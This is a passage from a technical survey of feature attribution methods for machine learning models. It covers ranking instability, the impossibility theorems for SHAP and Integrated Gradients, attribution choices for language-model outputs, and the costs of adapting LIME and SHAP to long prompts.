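By the theorem, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if strongly correlated features can swap order of importance between models. Suppose income matters more than debt in model A, and debt matters more than income in model B. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say income. If the ranking is stable, income also comes first for model B, so the ranking is not faithful to B. Putting debt first would make it unfaithful to A.

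The proof is short because a single ranking cannot match two models that differ. How much the theorem matters in practice depends on how often equally good models differ. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. In simulations with a correlation of 0.7, two features with equal effects swapped ranks in about half of the comparisons between models, but features whose effects differed by 0.2 never did. They also argue that rankings for single predictions are on average at least as unstable as global ones, if the randomness of training is independent of the case being explained.

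Their remedy is to train many models with different random seeds, average the importance scores and report a tie where the remaining difference is too small to trust. In one simulation, averaging 25 models reduced the rate at which correlated features swapped ranks from 16–19 percent to 3–4 percent. Two closely related measurements in the breast cancer data still swapped ranks 29.8 percent of the time with 25 models, and the rate reached zero only with 50. Caraker and colleagues suggest starting with five models and adding more only for doubtful pairs, which would take about 12 on average. Even this smaller number requires the training data and the ability to retrain, which users of a commercial model do not have.

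The averaged ranking describes what models trained in this way tend to rely on, which is useful to someone studying the data or the training procedure. But if the particular model that refused someone a loan uses only x₁, a ranking that ties x₁ with x₂ describes that model wrongly.

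## What can be inferred from an attribution score

Even an exact score that stays the same in every run does not necessarily show what would happen if the feature changed a little, though readers often assume it does. For instance, a borrower whose income has a negative score may conclude that a slightly higher income would help. A model with a single feature is enough to check whether that conclusion follows from the score.

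With one feature, the Shapley value is φ = f(x) − E f, where E f is the model's average output over the baseline distribution. The baseline here is uniform on [−1, 1].

Suppose f(x) = x. At x = 0, the output and the average output are both 0, so the score is 0. Yet the output rises by one unit for every unit added to x.

Suppose that f(x) = 1 − |x|, which peaks at 0 and slopes down on both sides. At x = 0.25 the output is 0.75 and the average output is 0.5, so the score is +0.25, but raising x lowers the output. The sign of the score gives the wrong direction for half of the range: between 0 and 0.5 the score is positive but the output falls as x rises, and below −0.5 the score is negative but the output rises.

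Both scores are correct, but they measure how high the output is compared with its average. The borrower wants to know the output's slope, or how much it would change if a feature changed slightly. Enouen and Liu (2025) therefore consider it a mistake to test SHAP as if it were a gradient (*InstaSHAP*).

A score can also mislead about which of two features matters at a given input. In the next model, the two features are independent, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

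| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 |

At the input (1, 1), changing x₂ has no effect, because the output is 1 whenever x₁ is 1. With marginal removal, the average output v is 0.5 when no features are kept, 1 with x₁ alone, 1.5 with x₂ alone and 1 with both. x₁ therefore scores 0 even though it determines the output here, because it adds 0.5 if it comes first and −0.5 if it comes second. x₂ scores 0.5, because it adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) constructs models with the same defect whose inputs and outputs vary continuously. A non-zero exact marginal score proves that the model uses the feature, but perhaps only at other inputs.

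A score also does not show that a feature is related to the outcome in the world. Suppose one sensor records a patient's temperature plus an error caused by the heat of the room, and a second sensor records only the heat of the room. A good model estimates the patient's temperature by subtracting the second reading from the first. The second reading then gets a non-zero score, although it is unrelated to the patient's temperature. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable, and *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists SHAP, LIME and plain gradients among the methods that give scores to suppressors. The score correctly shows that the model uses the reading, but it would mislead a doctor looking for symptoms.

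### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that failures like those of the one-feature models are general. Their theorem concerns a single fixed model, unlike Caraker and colleagues' theorem about rankings that change between equally good models.

It applies to every attribution method that satisfies efficiency, also called completeness, and linearity. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score that its own function would get alone. For any such model, the two properties together fix the score of feature j at fⱼ(xⱼ) − E fⱼ, the formula from the one-feature examples.

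SHAP with marginal removal has both properties. Conditional removal lacks linearity when features are correlated, since it can give credit to a column that the model ignores. Another method with both properties is Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017. It moves in a straight line from a baseline input b to the actual input x and adds up the gradient along the way:

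Aᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. With one feature, the integral undoes the derivative and the score is f(x) − f(b), as for SHAP with a fixed baseline. Averaging over many baselines gives f(x) − E f again.

The theorem also assumes that the class of possible models includes piecewise linear functions, which neural networks can represent with ReLU units (units that output their input when it is positive and 0 otherwise). It further assumes that the baseline distribution gives some probability to values outside the neighbourhood, so that the model's behaviour there affects the average.

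Bilodeau and colleagues treat an inference from a score as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that the model is constant in feature j within a distance δ of the input, and the alternative that it varies substantially there. A test takes the scores and returns a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. Its specificity is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, and its sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when it is false. Someone who ignores the scores and rejects with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, so the two add up to 1. According to the theorem, no test that uses only the scores can guarantee a higher sum:

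specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

In the one-feature case, a model can have any score s at x = 0 and still be flat there. One such model outputs 0 for every x between −0.5 and 0.5, and outside this interval its output changes in a straight line until it reaches −4s at both ends of the range. Its average output is −s, so its score at x = 0 is s. Adding x to this model changes neither the output at 0 nor the average, so the score is still s, but the output now rises with x near 0. Subtracting x instead gives a model with the same score whose output falls near 0.

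A test receives only s, so it must reject with the same probability p for the flat model and the rising one. It is therefore correct with probability 1 − p for the flat model and p for the rising one. The same argument applies to a test for whether the output rises or falls.

### Evidence from trained networks

One objection is that the theorem is a worst-case result. Specificity and sensitivity here describe the least favourable model of each kind, and training might rarely produce such models. Scores could still usually be a good guide for the networks people actually train.

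Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on real tabular and image data. For each dataset, they repeatedly trained neural networks to high accuracy, computed SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores, and compared the scores with how the networks behaved near the input. The first task was to tell whether the output rose or fell with a feature, which a person seeking a different decision would want to know. The second was to tell whether the output depended on the feature at all near the input, which matters for detecting a misleading cue such as a watermark. Sensitivity and specificity added up to about 1, including for the first task on a wine-quality dataset and the second on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs.

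Some tests were right more than half of the time, but so was random guessing, because one answer was more common than the other. If the output rises with a feature in 80 percent of cases, always answering "rises" is right 80 percent of the time without using any attribution score, but its sensitivity and specificity still add up to 1.

These networks came from ordinary training, so the experiments weaken the objection considerably. The failures also occur in simple models such as 1 − |x|, where the score has the wrong sign over half of the range. But the experiments tested only two kinds of inference about small neighbourhoods, so they do not show that the scores are useless for every purpose.

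### Models known to be simple

The theorem does not hold for linear models, because their slope cannot change outside the neighbourhood to produce an arbitrary score. If f(x) = ax + b, the score is a times the difference between x and its mean, so dividing the score by that difference gives the slope a exactly. For f(x) = x at x = 0.25, the score is 0.25 and the slope is 0.25/0.25 = 1. This calculation fails only when x equals its mean, as in the first example, because the score is then zero whatever the slope. The calculation also requires knowing that the model is linear. For 1 − |x| at x = 0.25, it would also give a slope of 1, although the true slope is −1.

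In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) generalise the point. They start with all the models a reader considers possible and rule out first those that disagree with the prediction, then those that disagree with the explanation. They call an explanation informative if the second step also narrows down what the model could output on a random sample of other inputs.

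In the second one-feature example, the prediction is 0.75 and the score is 0.25, so a reader can infer that the model's average output is 0.5, and nothing else. If the model may be a decision tree of any depth, this average rules out no pattern of outputs on a finite sample, because the tree can isolate each sampled input in a tiny region and adjust its output elsewhere to keep the average at 0.5. If the reader knows that the tree has a single split, at 0, the score is very informative, because the output on the other half of the range must then be 0.25.

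Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP with marginal removal is informative for trees only if their depth is limited. For trees of unlimited depth, any finite number of explanations is still uninformative, so collecting SHAP scores for a whole dataset does not help. Their criterion is strict because it counts only what a reader can exclude with certainty, and they accept that scores can be useful heuristics for debugging or exploring data. Their proofs cover tabular data, and they leave text for later work.

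### Gradients and LIME

The theorem does not cover plain gradients, because they do not generally add up to the output minus its average. They also give the correct answer to both one-feature questions, with a slope of 1 for the first model and −1 for the second. However, a gradient describes a function only in an infinitely small neighbourhood. The function x + 0.01 sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.01, but its gradient swings between −9 and 11. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, but become informative if there is a limit on how fast the gradient can change.

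Like gradients, LIME falls outside the theorem because its scores need not add up to the right total. But it covers a larger neighbourhood than a gradient does. A straight line fitted to the wavy function over a range such as −0.25 to 0.25 has a slope very close to 1, so the ripples barely affect it. The slope can still depend on the range. For 1 − |x| around x = 0.25, an evenly weighted line has a slope of −1 if the range is 0 to 0.5 and about −0.48 if it is −0.5 to 1, because the wider range includes part of the rising side. Günther and colleagues list LIME among the variants of gradients, but their negative results apply directly only to explanations computed from the raw gradient at the input, and LIME does not compute its scores that way.

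No attribution method can always give useful advice about what to change and also produce scores that vary smoothly between similar cases. Suppose a lender rejects applicants in the middle of a range and accepts those at either end. The shorter route to acceptance is up for an applicant just above the centre and down for one just below it. Scores that recommend the shorter route must therefore change abruptly at the centre.

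### Asking the model directly

Someone who can state their question exactly may not need an attribution score. For example, to check whether raising x from 0.25 raises the output of the model 1 − |x|, they can run it at 0.3 and see that the output drops from 0.75 to 0.7. Based on their theorem, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then evaluating the model repeatedly to solve it.

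Random queries can provably detect whether a model varies near an input x, provided that its output cannot change faster than some known rate L. Suppose the output differs from f(x), its value at x, by at least ε somewhere within a distance δ of x. It must then differ from f(x) over a stretch at least ε/L long. The neighbourhood is 2δ wide, so a random point in it falls in that stretch with a probability of at least ε/(2Lδ). With L = 1, δ = 0.25 and ε = 0.05, this is at least 10 percent, and 22 queries find a difference more than 90 percent of the time. If the model is flat, no query finds a difference, so the specificity is 1. If L is 1,000, the guaranteed probability per query falls to 0.01 percent, and it takes about 23,000 queries to guarantee a sensitivity of 90 percent.

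Enouen and Liu reply that SHAP can answer the same questions if it is computed for every value of the feature rather than just one. For 1 − |x|, the scores trace the curve 0.5 − |x|, which has the same slope as the model. This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns scores at a single input. But running the model at those values gives a curve of the same shape with less computation, so the reply shows what SHAP scores mean but gives little reason to prefer them for this task.

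Reading a score as a feature's separate effect also works only if features don't interact. Enouen and Liu regard interactions as SHAP's real limitation. They suggest training an additive model on the same data and distrusting SHAP if that model is much less accurate than the original. On photographs of 200 bird species, an ordinary network identified 65.0 percent correctly, and a network that added up separate contributions from image patches identified 33.2 percent. Enouen and Liu acknowledge that a better training method might narrow this gap, but it is still a reason not to read patch scores as separate causes.

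### Integrated Gradients in a language model

Nguyen argues that a score's meaning depends on the question the analyst has specified. Nguyen also found that a language model, OLMoE-1B-7B, can break one of the theorem's premises. OLMoE-1B-7B is a mixture of experts, which means that some of its layers contain many blocks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. As Integrated Gradients moves from the baseline to the real input, the router may switch experts and the output may jump. Gradients do not capture jumps. For example, if a function is 0 below 0.5 and 1 above it, its gradient is zero on both sides, so Integrated Gradients gives a score of 0 even though the output changes by 1.

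Nguyen measured the gap between the sum of the scores and the actual change in the output, as a percentage of that change. Over 60 questions, the median gap was 56 percent with 20 steps along the path, 121 percent with 50 and 47 percent with 200. When Nguyen kept the router's choices fixed at those for the real input, the gap fell steadily from 37 percent with 50 steps to 17 percent with 200. Most of the error therefore came from the router switching between experts.

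Integrated Gradients does not satisfy efficiency on this model, so it falls outside the conditions of Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that the method must fail here, but this is not evidence that it succeeds. Exact SHAP scores cannot fall outside the theorem for the same reason, because they always satisfy efficiency, however abruptly the model's output changes.

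Nguyen also tested the rankings by removing input tokens in order of their scores and, in a second test, restoring them in that order. Both tests measured the effect on the model's score for each generated token. The rankings still did better than random ones for 91 percent of generated tokens under deletion and 78 percent under insertion. The size of the efficiency gap was only weakly related to success, with rank correlations of −0.26 and −0.22.

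These results would be compatible with the theorem even if its premise held. Deleting a token is a large change, whereas the theorem concerns behaviour close to the input, and beating a random order is a low standard. The tests support using the ranking to find tokens whose removal would affect a particular generated token, but they do not show how the model would respond if the user reworded the prompt.

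## What is being explained when the output is a text

A classifier's score can serve directly as v(S), but a generated answer has a separate probability for each of its tokens. For a prompt x and an answer with the tokens y₁ to y_T, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

p(y₁ … y_T | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_T | x, y₁ … y_{T−1})

Before applying LIME or SHAP, an analyst must choose whether to explain one of these factors, the whole product, or a property of the text such as its meaning. The analyst must also decide whether to count generated tokens as features, since they serve as inputs for later tokens.

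### The Attribution Contract

Nguyen recommends stating the choices openly, in what the paper calls an Attribution Contract. It has five elements:

- **Score:** the number to explain, such as the logit or log-probability of a token.
- **Conditioning:** the parts of the input that stay fixed. The model still reads them, but the attribution method never removes or changes them.
- **Output:** the token or stretch of text that the explanation is about.
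- **Process:** how the model generates its output, for example one token at a time from left to right.
- **Eligible features:** the parts of the input that can receive a score.

Nguyen's example is a prompt that asks for a French translation of "The dog is black", to which the model replies "Le chien est noir". Three contracts are possible for this reply:

| Setting | Score | Fixed | Eligible features |
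|---|---|---|---|
| Local next-token | log-probability of "noir" | nothing | the prompt and "Le chien est" |
| Prompt-conditioned | log-probability of "noir" | "Le chien est" | the prompt |
| Span-level | log-probability of the whole reply | the whole reply | the prompt |

In the local next-token setting, most of the attribution goes to "Le chien est", because these words help predict the next word. In the prompt-conditioned setting, it goes mainly to "black", the English word that "noir" translates. The span-level setting also covers the choice of "chien", so "dog" should matter more there.

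The first two settings can give the same word different values, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the score of "noir" is 0 without "black" and without the French prefix, 2 with only "black", 3 with only the prefix, and 8 with both. In the local setting, "black" adds 2 if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 3.5. The prefix gets 4.5. In the prompt-conditioned setting, the prefix is always present, so "black" gets 8 − 3 = 5. The local values add up to the full score of 8, while the prompt-conditioned value covers only the 5 points that the prompt adds to the prefix's 3.

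The log-probability of the whole reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. By the additivity axiom, the Shapley value of "dog" for the reply is therefore the sum of its values for the individual French tokens.

### How much the contract changes the scores

Nguyen measured the effect of these choices with Integrated Gradients on OLMoE-1B-7B, using 120 questions from a public dataset and answers of up to 16 tokens. In the local next-token setting, the attribution was divided as follows:

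| Part of the input | Share of attribution |
|---|---|
| Template tokens | 36% |
| The model's own generated prefix | 29% |
| The user's question | 25% |
| System prompt | 10% |

The system prompt contains standing instructions, and template tokens mark where each part of the conversation begins and ends. Much of the template tokens' share went to the one that marks the start of the text and carries no content.

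Fixing the generated prefix changed the ranking of the prompt tokens as well as the totals. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.63, and only about half of the top five tokens stayed the same.

The choice of score mattered about as much. For the same token, the correlation between rankings was 0.57 for the logit and the log-probability, 0.62 for the logit and the probability, and 0.47 for the probability and the log-probability.

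The logit can change when the probability does not. If removing a word lowered all three logits in the earlier example of "The dog chased" by 1, the logit of "cat" would fall from 2.0 to 1.0 but its probability would stay at 0.659. Probability and log-probability always rise and fall together, but equal changes in probability can be unequal changes in log-probability. A fall from 0.2 to 0.1 is the same size as a fall from 0.9 to 0.8 in probability, but almost six times as large in log-probability.

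These figures come from one attribution method, one model and short answers. Integrated Gradients has large efficiency gaps on this model, so some of the reordering may be numerical error. The shares could differ for long answers, where the generated prefix makes up more of the input.

### Mistaking a next-token map for an account of the prompt

Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for concluding that the question hardly mattered because the generated prefix received more attribution. Suppose a model summarises a document and includes a fact that the document does not contain. A developer runs an attribution method on the invented word, with both the document and the summary generated so far as features. If most of the attribution goes to the summary, the developer would commit this fallacy by concluding that the document had nothing to do with the error.

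The map shows only which tokens helped to predict the next one. To find out which passage of the document contributed to the error, the developer should hold the summary constant up to the invented word and score only the document. The first map could lead the developer to change how the model continues its own text, and the second to correct a misleading passage in the source.

Faithfulness tests must use the same contract as the scores. Nguyen recommends removing only eligible features, keeping the fixed parts unchanged, and measuring the change in the chosen score. The deletion tests in the previous section used the local next-token contract, so their results do not show that the rankings explain the prompt's influence.

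### Influence that passes through the answer

Fixing the prefix, the output text before the word being explained, can hide part of the prompt's influence. Suppose a model translates "a black dog" as "un chien noir". The adjective is "noir" rather than the feminine "noire" because "chien" is masculine. "Dog" therefore affects the ending of "noir", but mainly by causing the model to write "chien". If "chien" stays fixed, removing "dog" from the prompt may barely change the probability of "noir".

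The span-level score does not have this gap, because its sum over the tokens includes the effect of "dog" on "chien". The gap matters when explaining only a later part of the text, such as the final answer after several steps of reasoning.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, address it with a method called CAGE. For every generated token or sentence, CAGE first uses an ordinary attribution method to score the influence of all earlier text. It sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest to add up to 1. It then passes each generated token's share back to the text that influenced that token, until all of it reaches the prompt.

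Suppose the direct shares for "chien" are 0.9 from "dog" and 0.1 from "black", and those for "noir" are 0.5 from "black", 0.1 from "dog" and 0.4 from "chien". CAGE divides the 0.4 from "chien" in the ratio 9 to 1:

- dog: 0.1 + 0.4 · 0.9 = 0.46
- black: 0.5 + 0.4 · 0.1 = 0.54

Counting only direct influence would give "dog" 0.1 and "black" 0.5. For longer texts, CAGE puts the direct shares into a matrix A and computes

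Y = A(I − A)⁻¹ = A + A² + A³ + …

where I is the identity matrix, A contains the direct influences, A² the influences that pass through one generated token, and so on.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on arithmetic word problems with added irrelevant sentences. They explained the final answer and counted how many relevant sentences received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the attribution. CAGE did better than direct attribution in 17 of 20 combinations of model and attribution method. For a method that deletes one sentence at a time, the score on Qwen 3 4B rose from 0.19 to 0.44, but for Integrated Gradients on Qwen 3 8B it did not improve.

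This measure favours methods that spread attribution evenly, and passing shares back through several steps tends to even them out. The deletion tests are stronger evidence. Walker and Ewetz removed the highest-ranked prompt sentences one after another and measured the probability of the original output. CAGE's rankings did better in all 80 comparisons on three datasets, with average improvements of 16 percent on the arithmetic problems and 11 percent on the other two datasets.

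CAGE still simplifies how influence travels. It discards negative influence, so a sentence that made the answer less likely gets no score. Walker and Ewetz report that keeping negative scores made the results worse, because positive and negative influences cancel along the paths. CAGE also divides credit in fixed proportions. If a reasoning step mentions five apples and three pears, and the final answer uses only the apples, the prompt sentence about pears still receives credit.

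Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, trace influence inside the model instead. The score of an earlier token i for one target token is

Attr(i) = Mᵢ · (0.5 Sᵢ + 0.5 Iᵢ)

Mᵢ is token i's share of the attention paths that run through the model's layers and end at the target. Sᵢ measures curvature (how quickly the gradient changes), which can reveal an influence where the gradient is zero. Iᵢ measures how much masking token i changes the probabilities for the target position.

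The paths in HETA can pass through the model's internal representation of "chien", so "dog" can get credit for information that reaches "noir" through it. But HETA keeps the text fixed, so it does not account for the possibility that the model would have written a different noun without "dog". CAGE at least approximates that effect.

The experiments provide little evidence about this kind of influence. For the main new test, Pramanik and colleagues built 2,000 texts by joining an irrelevant story, a science passage and a question about the passage. They explained only the first token of the answer, when the model had not yet generated any text. HETA ranked first, scoring 4.80 on the model GPT-J against 3.60 for the next-best method. The score is defined as the share of attribution on relevant words minus the share on the story. By that definition it cannot exceed 1, so the size of the reported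 advantage is hard to interpret. HETA also needs access to the model's internals and uses more time and memory than simpler methods.

### Turning a whole answer into one number

A rule that turns a generated text into the single number that LIME and SHAP need is a scalarizer, a term from Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*. Their framework, MExGen, adapts LIME and SHAP to tasks such as summarising a document or answering questions about it. It offers several kinds of scalarizer:

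- **Log-probability:** the average log-probability of the original answer's tokens when the model reads the masked prompt.
- **Embedding similarity:** the model writes a new answer to the masked prompt, another model turns each answer into a list of numbers, and the scalarizer measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction.
- **BERTScore:** a language model represents each token of the two answers in its context, and the scalarizer measures how well the tokens match.
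- **Entailment:** a separate model estimates the log-odds that the original answer implies the new one.

MExGen also includes two scalarizers that ask how likely an auxiliary model would be to produce the original answer from the new one.

The log-probability scalarizer keeps the original answer fixed. It may need the probability of every token in the vocabulary, because masking can push the original words off a list of the most probable tokens. The other scalarizers need only text, so they work with commercial models that don't provide token probabilities. The model writes a new answer each time, so these scalarizers also include influence that passes through earlier generated text. Nguyen therefore treats writing a new answer as a different contract from scoring the original one.

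Even text-based scalarizers can disagree. Suppose the original answer is "She was born in Houston" and the new one is "She was born in Dallas". Embedding similarity may stay high because the sentences differ by only one word, but the entailment score should fall sharply because they contradict each other.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the rankings that the scalarizers produced for summaries of news articles and for answers to questions. The table gives the average rank correlations. The two columns also differ in the model and the attribution algorithm.

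| Pair of scalarizers | Summaries | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity and BERTScore | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| BERTScore and entailment | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Embedding similarity and entailment | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Log-probability and BERTScore | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Log-probability and embedding similarity | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Log-probability and entailment | 0.55 | 0.44 |

The text-based scalarizers agree fairly well with each other but much less with log-probability. One likely reason is that a probability can change without changing the text. If masking a sentence lowers the probability of a token from 0.99 to 0.6, and the software always picks the most likely token, the model still writes the same word. Only the log-probability scalarizer then assigns the sentence any influence.

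In automated tests, Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the highest-ranked parts of the input and measured the change in the output with different scalarizers. A ranking usually did best when the same scalarizer had produced it, but log-probability rankings did well on every measure. They therefore recommend log-probability where it is available. Among the text-based scalarizers, BERTScore came closest to log-probability.

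Monteiro Paes and colleagues showed explanations of news summaries to 88 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company. The practitioners judged the BERTScore explanations more faithful in 57 percent of the judgements and the log-probability explanations in 35 percent. They also preferred the BERTScore explanations, by 64 to 31 percent. An earlier version of the paper, by Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 50 to 65 percent for the faithfulness result, so the majority may be slim.

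Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that text-only access may sometimes involve no loss. Their study supports this only weakly, because participants judged highlighted articles and summaries and did not test how the model responded to changes. As they acknowledge, the study measured how people perceived the explanations, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

### When the same prompt gives different answers

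Language models usually sample their tokens at random, so v(S) is random under a text-based scalarizer. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines which Shapley properties still hold in this case.

Efficiency fails if the software generates a new answer every time the calculation uses a mask. With two features a and b, the Shapley values are

φ_a = ½[v(a) − v(∅)] + ½[v(a, b) − v(b)]

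φ_b = ½[v(b) − v(∅)] + ½[v(a, b) − v(a)]

When the two lines are added, the positive v(a) in the first should cancel the negative v(a) in the second. If the model's answer scores 0.8 the first time and 0.6 the second, an error of ½(0.8 − 0.6) = 0.1 remains. The other masks can leave similar errors, so the scores generally do not add up to the right total.

Naudot and colleagues list symmetry and the null player property as still holding, but only conditionally. If every measured contribution of a feature is zero, its score is zero. But even a feature that the model ignores will usually have non-zero measured contributions, because the answers with and without it are separate random draws. Its score is zero on average but rarely in a single calculation.

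Generating one answer per mask and storing its value restores all three properties. It also saves computation, because the software no longer runs the model repeatedly on the same mask. But the properties then hold only for the stored values, which are still random, so a feature the model ignores can receive a non-zero score even when the scores add up exactly. Naudot and colleagues warn that storing answers can make the model look less random than it is in use.

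Shortcuts that use fewer masks lose some properties even without randomness:

| Method | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values with new answers each time | no | if observed | if observed |
| Shapley values with stored answers | yes | yes | yes |
| Shapley values within a sliding window of neighbouring features | no | no | yes |
| Removing one feature at a time | no | yes | yes |

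Removing one word at a time from the film review gives scores of 4, 4 and 2. These add up to 10, although the output rises by only 3 from the empty review to the full one.

Averaging several answers per mask reduces the noise. Naudot and colleagues point out that it does not restore efficiency if the software draws new answers each time it evaluates the same mask. Storing one average per mask restores efficiency and brings the scores closer to those for the model's average behaviour, but using 25 answers per mask requires 25 times as many runs.

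The log-probability scalarizer avoids this noise because it calculates the probability of an existing answer instead of generating new ones. Its scores still apply only to that answer. If the model recommends one treatment in 60 percent of its replies and another in 40 percent, an explanation of a reply recommending the first does not explain why the model sometimes recommends the second.

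## How LIME and SHAP are adapted to long prompts

The three-word review had eight possible masks, but a prompt of 1,000 tokens, roughly two pages of English, has about 10³⁰¹. Any method can therefore test only a tiny fraction of them, and even that takes a lot of computation when each test is a call to a large language model.

LIME's software draws 5,000 masks for a text by default. KernelSHAP's default is twice the number of features plus 2,048, or 4,048 masks for a 1,000-token prompt if every token is a feature. Both methods remove half of the tokens on average, so a typical masked prompt has 500 tokens. Suppose the model writes a new 200-token answer for each masked prompt, and the provider charges an illustrative $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

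| Method | Model runs | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary answer | 1 | 1,000 | 200 | $0.006 |
| KernelSHAP, default | 4,048 | 2.0 million | 0.8 million | $18 |
| LIME, default | 5,000 | 2.5 million | 1.0 million | $22.50 |
| Ten masks per token | 10,000 | 5.0 million | 2.0 million | $45 |

Explaining one answer with LIME would therefore cost as much as generating 3,750 answers. A log-probability scalarizer would reduce the cost to about $10.50, because the model only has to process the original answer after each masked prompt.

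With this many features, the default settings also provide only four or five masks per feature, which is too few. In Musco and Witter's largest test, even ten per feature left median errors of 10 to 30 percent. Methods for long prompts therefore score fewer features, assume that most features do not matter, or replace the language model with something that takes less compute to run.

### Sentences first, then phrases

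MExGen, the framework of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, starts with large features and divides only the important ones:

1. Split the prompt into sentences and score each one.
2. Rescale the scores so that the lowest is −1 and the highest is 1.
3. Select the sentences that are among the k highest and also reach a threshold.
4. Split the selected sentences into phrases or words, and score these together with the remaining whole sentences.

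For example, scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 become −1, −0.75, 0 and 1. With k = 3 and a threshold of 1/3, which the researchers used for a small summarisation model, only the last sentence is split. The analyst can also exclude parts of the prompt from scoring, such as punctuation, standing instructions or the user's question.

Suppose the 1,000-token prompt has 40 sentences, and the method uses ten masks per feature. The first round takes 400 runs. If three sentences are then split into five phrases each, the second round has 52 features and takes 520 runs. The total is 920, compared with 10,000 for scoring every token at the same rate. The risk is that the method never examines the words in a sentence that scores low in the first round.

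MExGen can use several attribution algorithms. The simplest is leave-one-out, which removes each feature in turn and records how far the output score falls. C-LIME fits a linear surrogate as LIME does, but with five or ten masks per feature and at most two or three features removed at a time. Every masked version of a 40-sentence prompt therefore keeps at least 37 sentences, so the scores describe small changes to the full prompt. C-LIME also gives each number of removals the same total weight.

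L-SHAP averages marginal contributions as SHAP does, but varies only the features near the one it is scoring:

φᵢ = 1/(K + 1) · Σ [ v(N ∖ A) − v(N ∖ (A ∪ {i})) ] / C(m, |A|)

N is the set of all features, and m is the number of neighbours within a chosen distance of feature i. The sum runs over every set A of at most K neighbours, and features further away always stay in place. With neighbours up to two positions away and K = 2, computing the sum takes about nine model runs per feature, because adjacent features share many of their masks.

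The restriction can change how words rank, as the film review shows. With one neighbour on each side and K = 1, L-SHAP tests "never" with "fails" present, where it adds 4, and with "fails" absent, where it adds −3, so "never" scores the average, 0.5. "Fails" gets 1.75 and "impress" gets 1, whereas their exact Shapley values are 0.5 and 1.5. "Fails" therefore moves from last place to first, and the scores add up to 3.25 instead of 3. The review is an extreme case because its words interact strongly, but L-SHAP scores only approximate Shapley values.

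### How much the extra masks help

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared these algorithms with PartitionSHAP, a version of SHAP that divides a text into spans of tokens and gives every token in a span the same score. They took out the highest-ranked parts of each input until they had removed 20 percent of its tokens, and plotted the change in the output against the share removed. The table gives the area under this curve, where higher is better. XSUM and CNN/DM are collections of news articles to summarise, and SQuAD consists of questions about short passages. The rows use different output scores, so only numbers in the same row can be compared.

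| Data and model | PartitionSHAP | Leave-one-out | L-SHAP | C-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM, DistilBART | 9.4 | 13.1 | 13.8 | 13.6 |
| XSUM, Flan-UL2 | 13.7 | 16.7 | 17.4 | 17.2 |
| XSUM, Llama-3-8B | 20.2 | 22.1 | 22.2 | 22.4 |
| CNN/DM, DistilBART | 9.7 | 13.2 | 14.7 | 13.5 |
| CNN/DM, Flan-UL2 | 33.2 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 |
| CNN/DM, Llama-3-8B | 22.1 | 26.1 | 26.3 | 26.4 |
| SQuAD, Flan-T5-Large | 58.8 | 60.2 | 61.1 | 62.7 |
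| SQuAD, Llama-3-8B | 38.5 | 54.9 | 57.0 | 56.4 |

MExGen beat PartitionSHAP in seven of the eight rows, although PartitionSHAP had at least as many model runs. Some of MExGen's advantage probably comes from using sentences and phrases as features, since even leave-one-out beat PartitionSHAP in the same seven rows. PartitionSHAP won with Flan-UL2 on CNN/DM, possibly because it removes larger parts of the text at once.

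The gaps between MExGen's own algorithms are much smaller. The better of C-LIME and L-SHAP beat leave-one-out by 0.3 points in two rows and tied with it in another, and the largest gap was 2.5 points. For Flan-UL2 and Llama-3, all three algorithms scored the sentences with leave-one-out to save money, so they differed only in how they scored the smaller features. The test also suits leave-one-out, which by definition finds the single feature whose removal lowers the output score most. An analyst on a small budget could reasonably start with leave-one-out and use more masks only where several features seem to act together.

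C-LIME clearly outperformed ordinary LIME on DistilBART's XSUM summaries when both used the same features and the same number of runs. This was the only case where Monteiro Paes and colleagues could run both methods.

The alternative that takes the least compute is to ask the model itself to rank the parts of the input. On XSUM, Granite-3.3's rankings for its own summaries scored 9.5, against 18.9 for C-LIME. The larger DeepSeek-V3 came closer on CNN/DM, where its rankings scored 13.5, the same as leave-one-out, against 14.1 for C-LIME.

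People may care more about how the text is divided than about which algorithm is used. *CafGa* (Boyle et al., 2025) lets users choose the segments, and participants in its study found the resulting explanations more useful than those of PartitionSHAP and MExGen. This finding doesn't show that the explanations were more faithful to the model.

### Fewer masks than sentences

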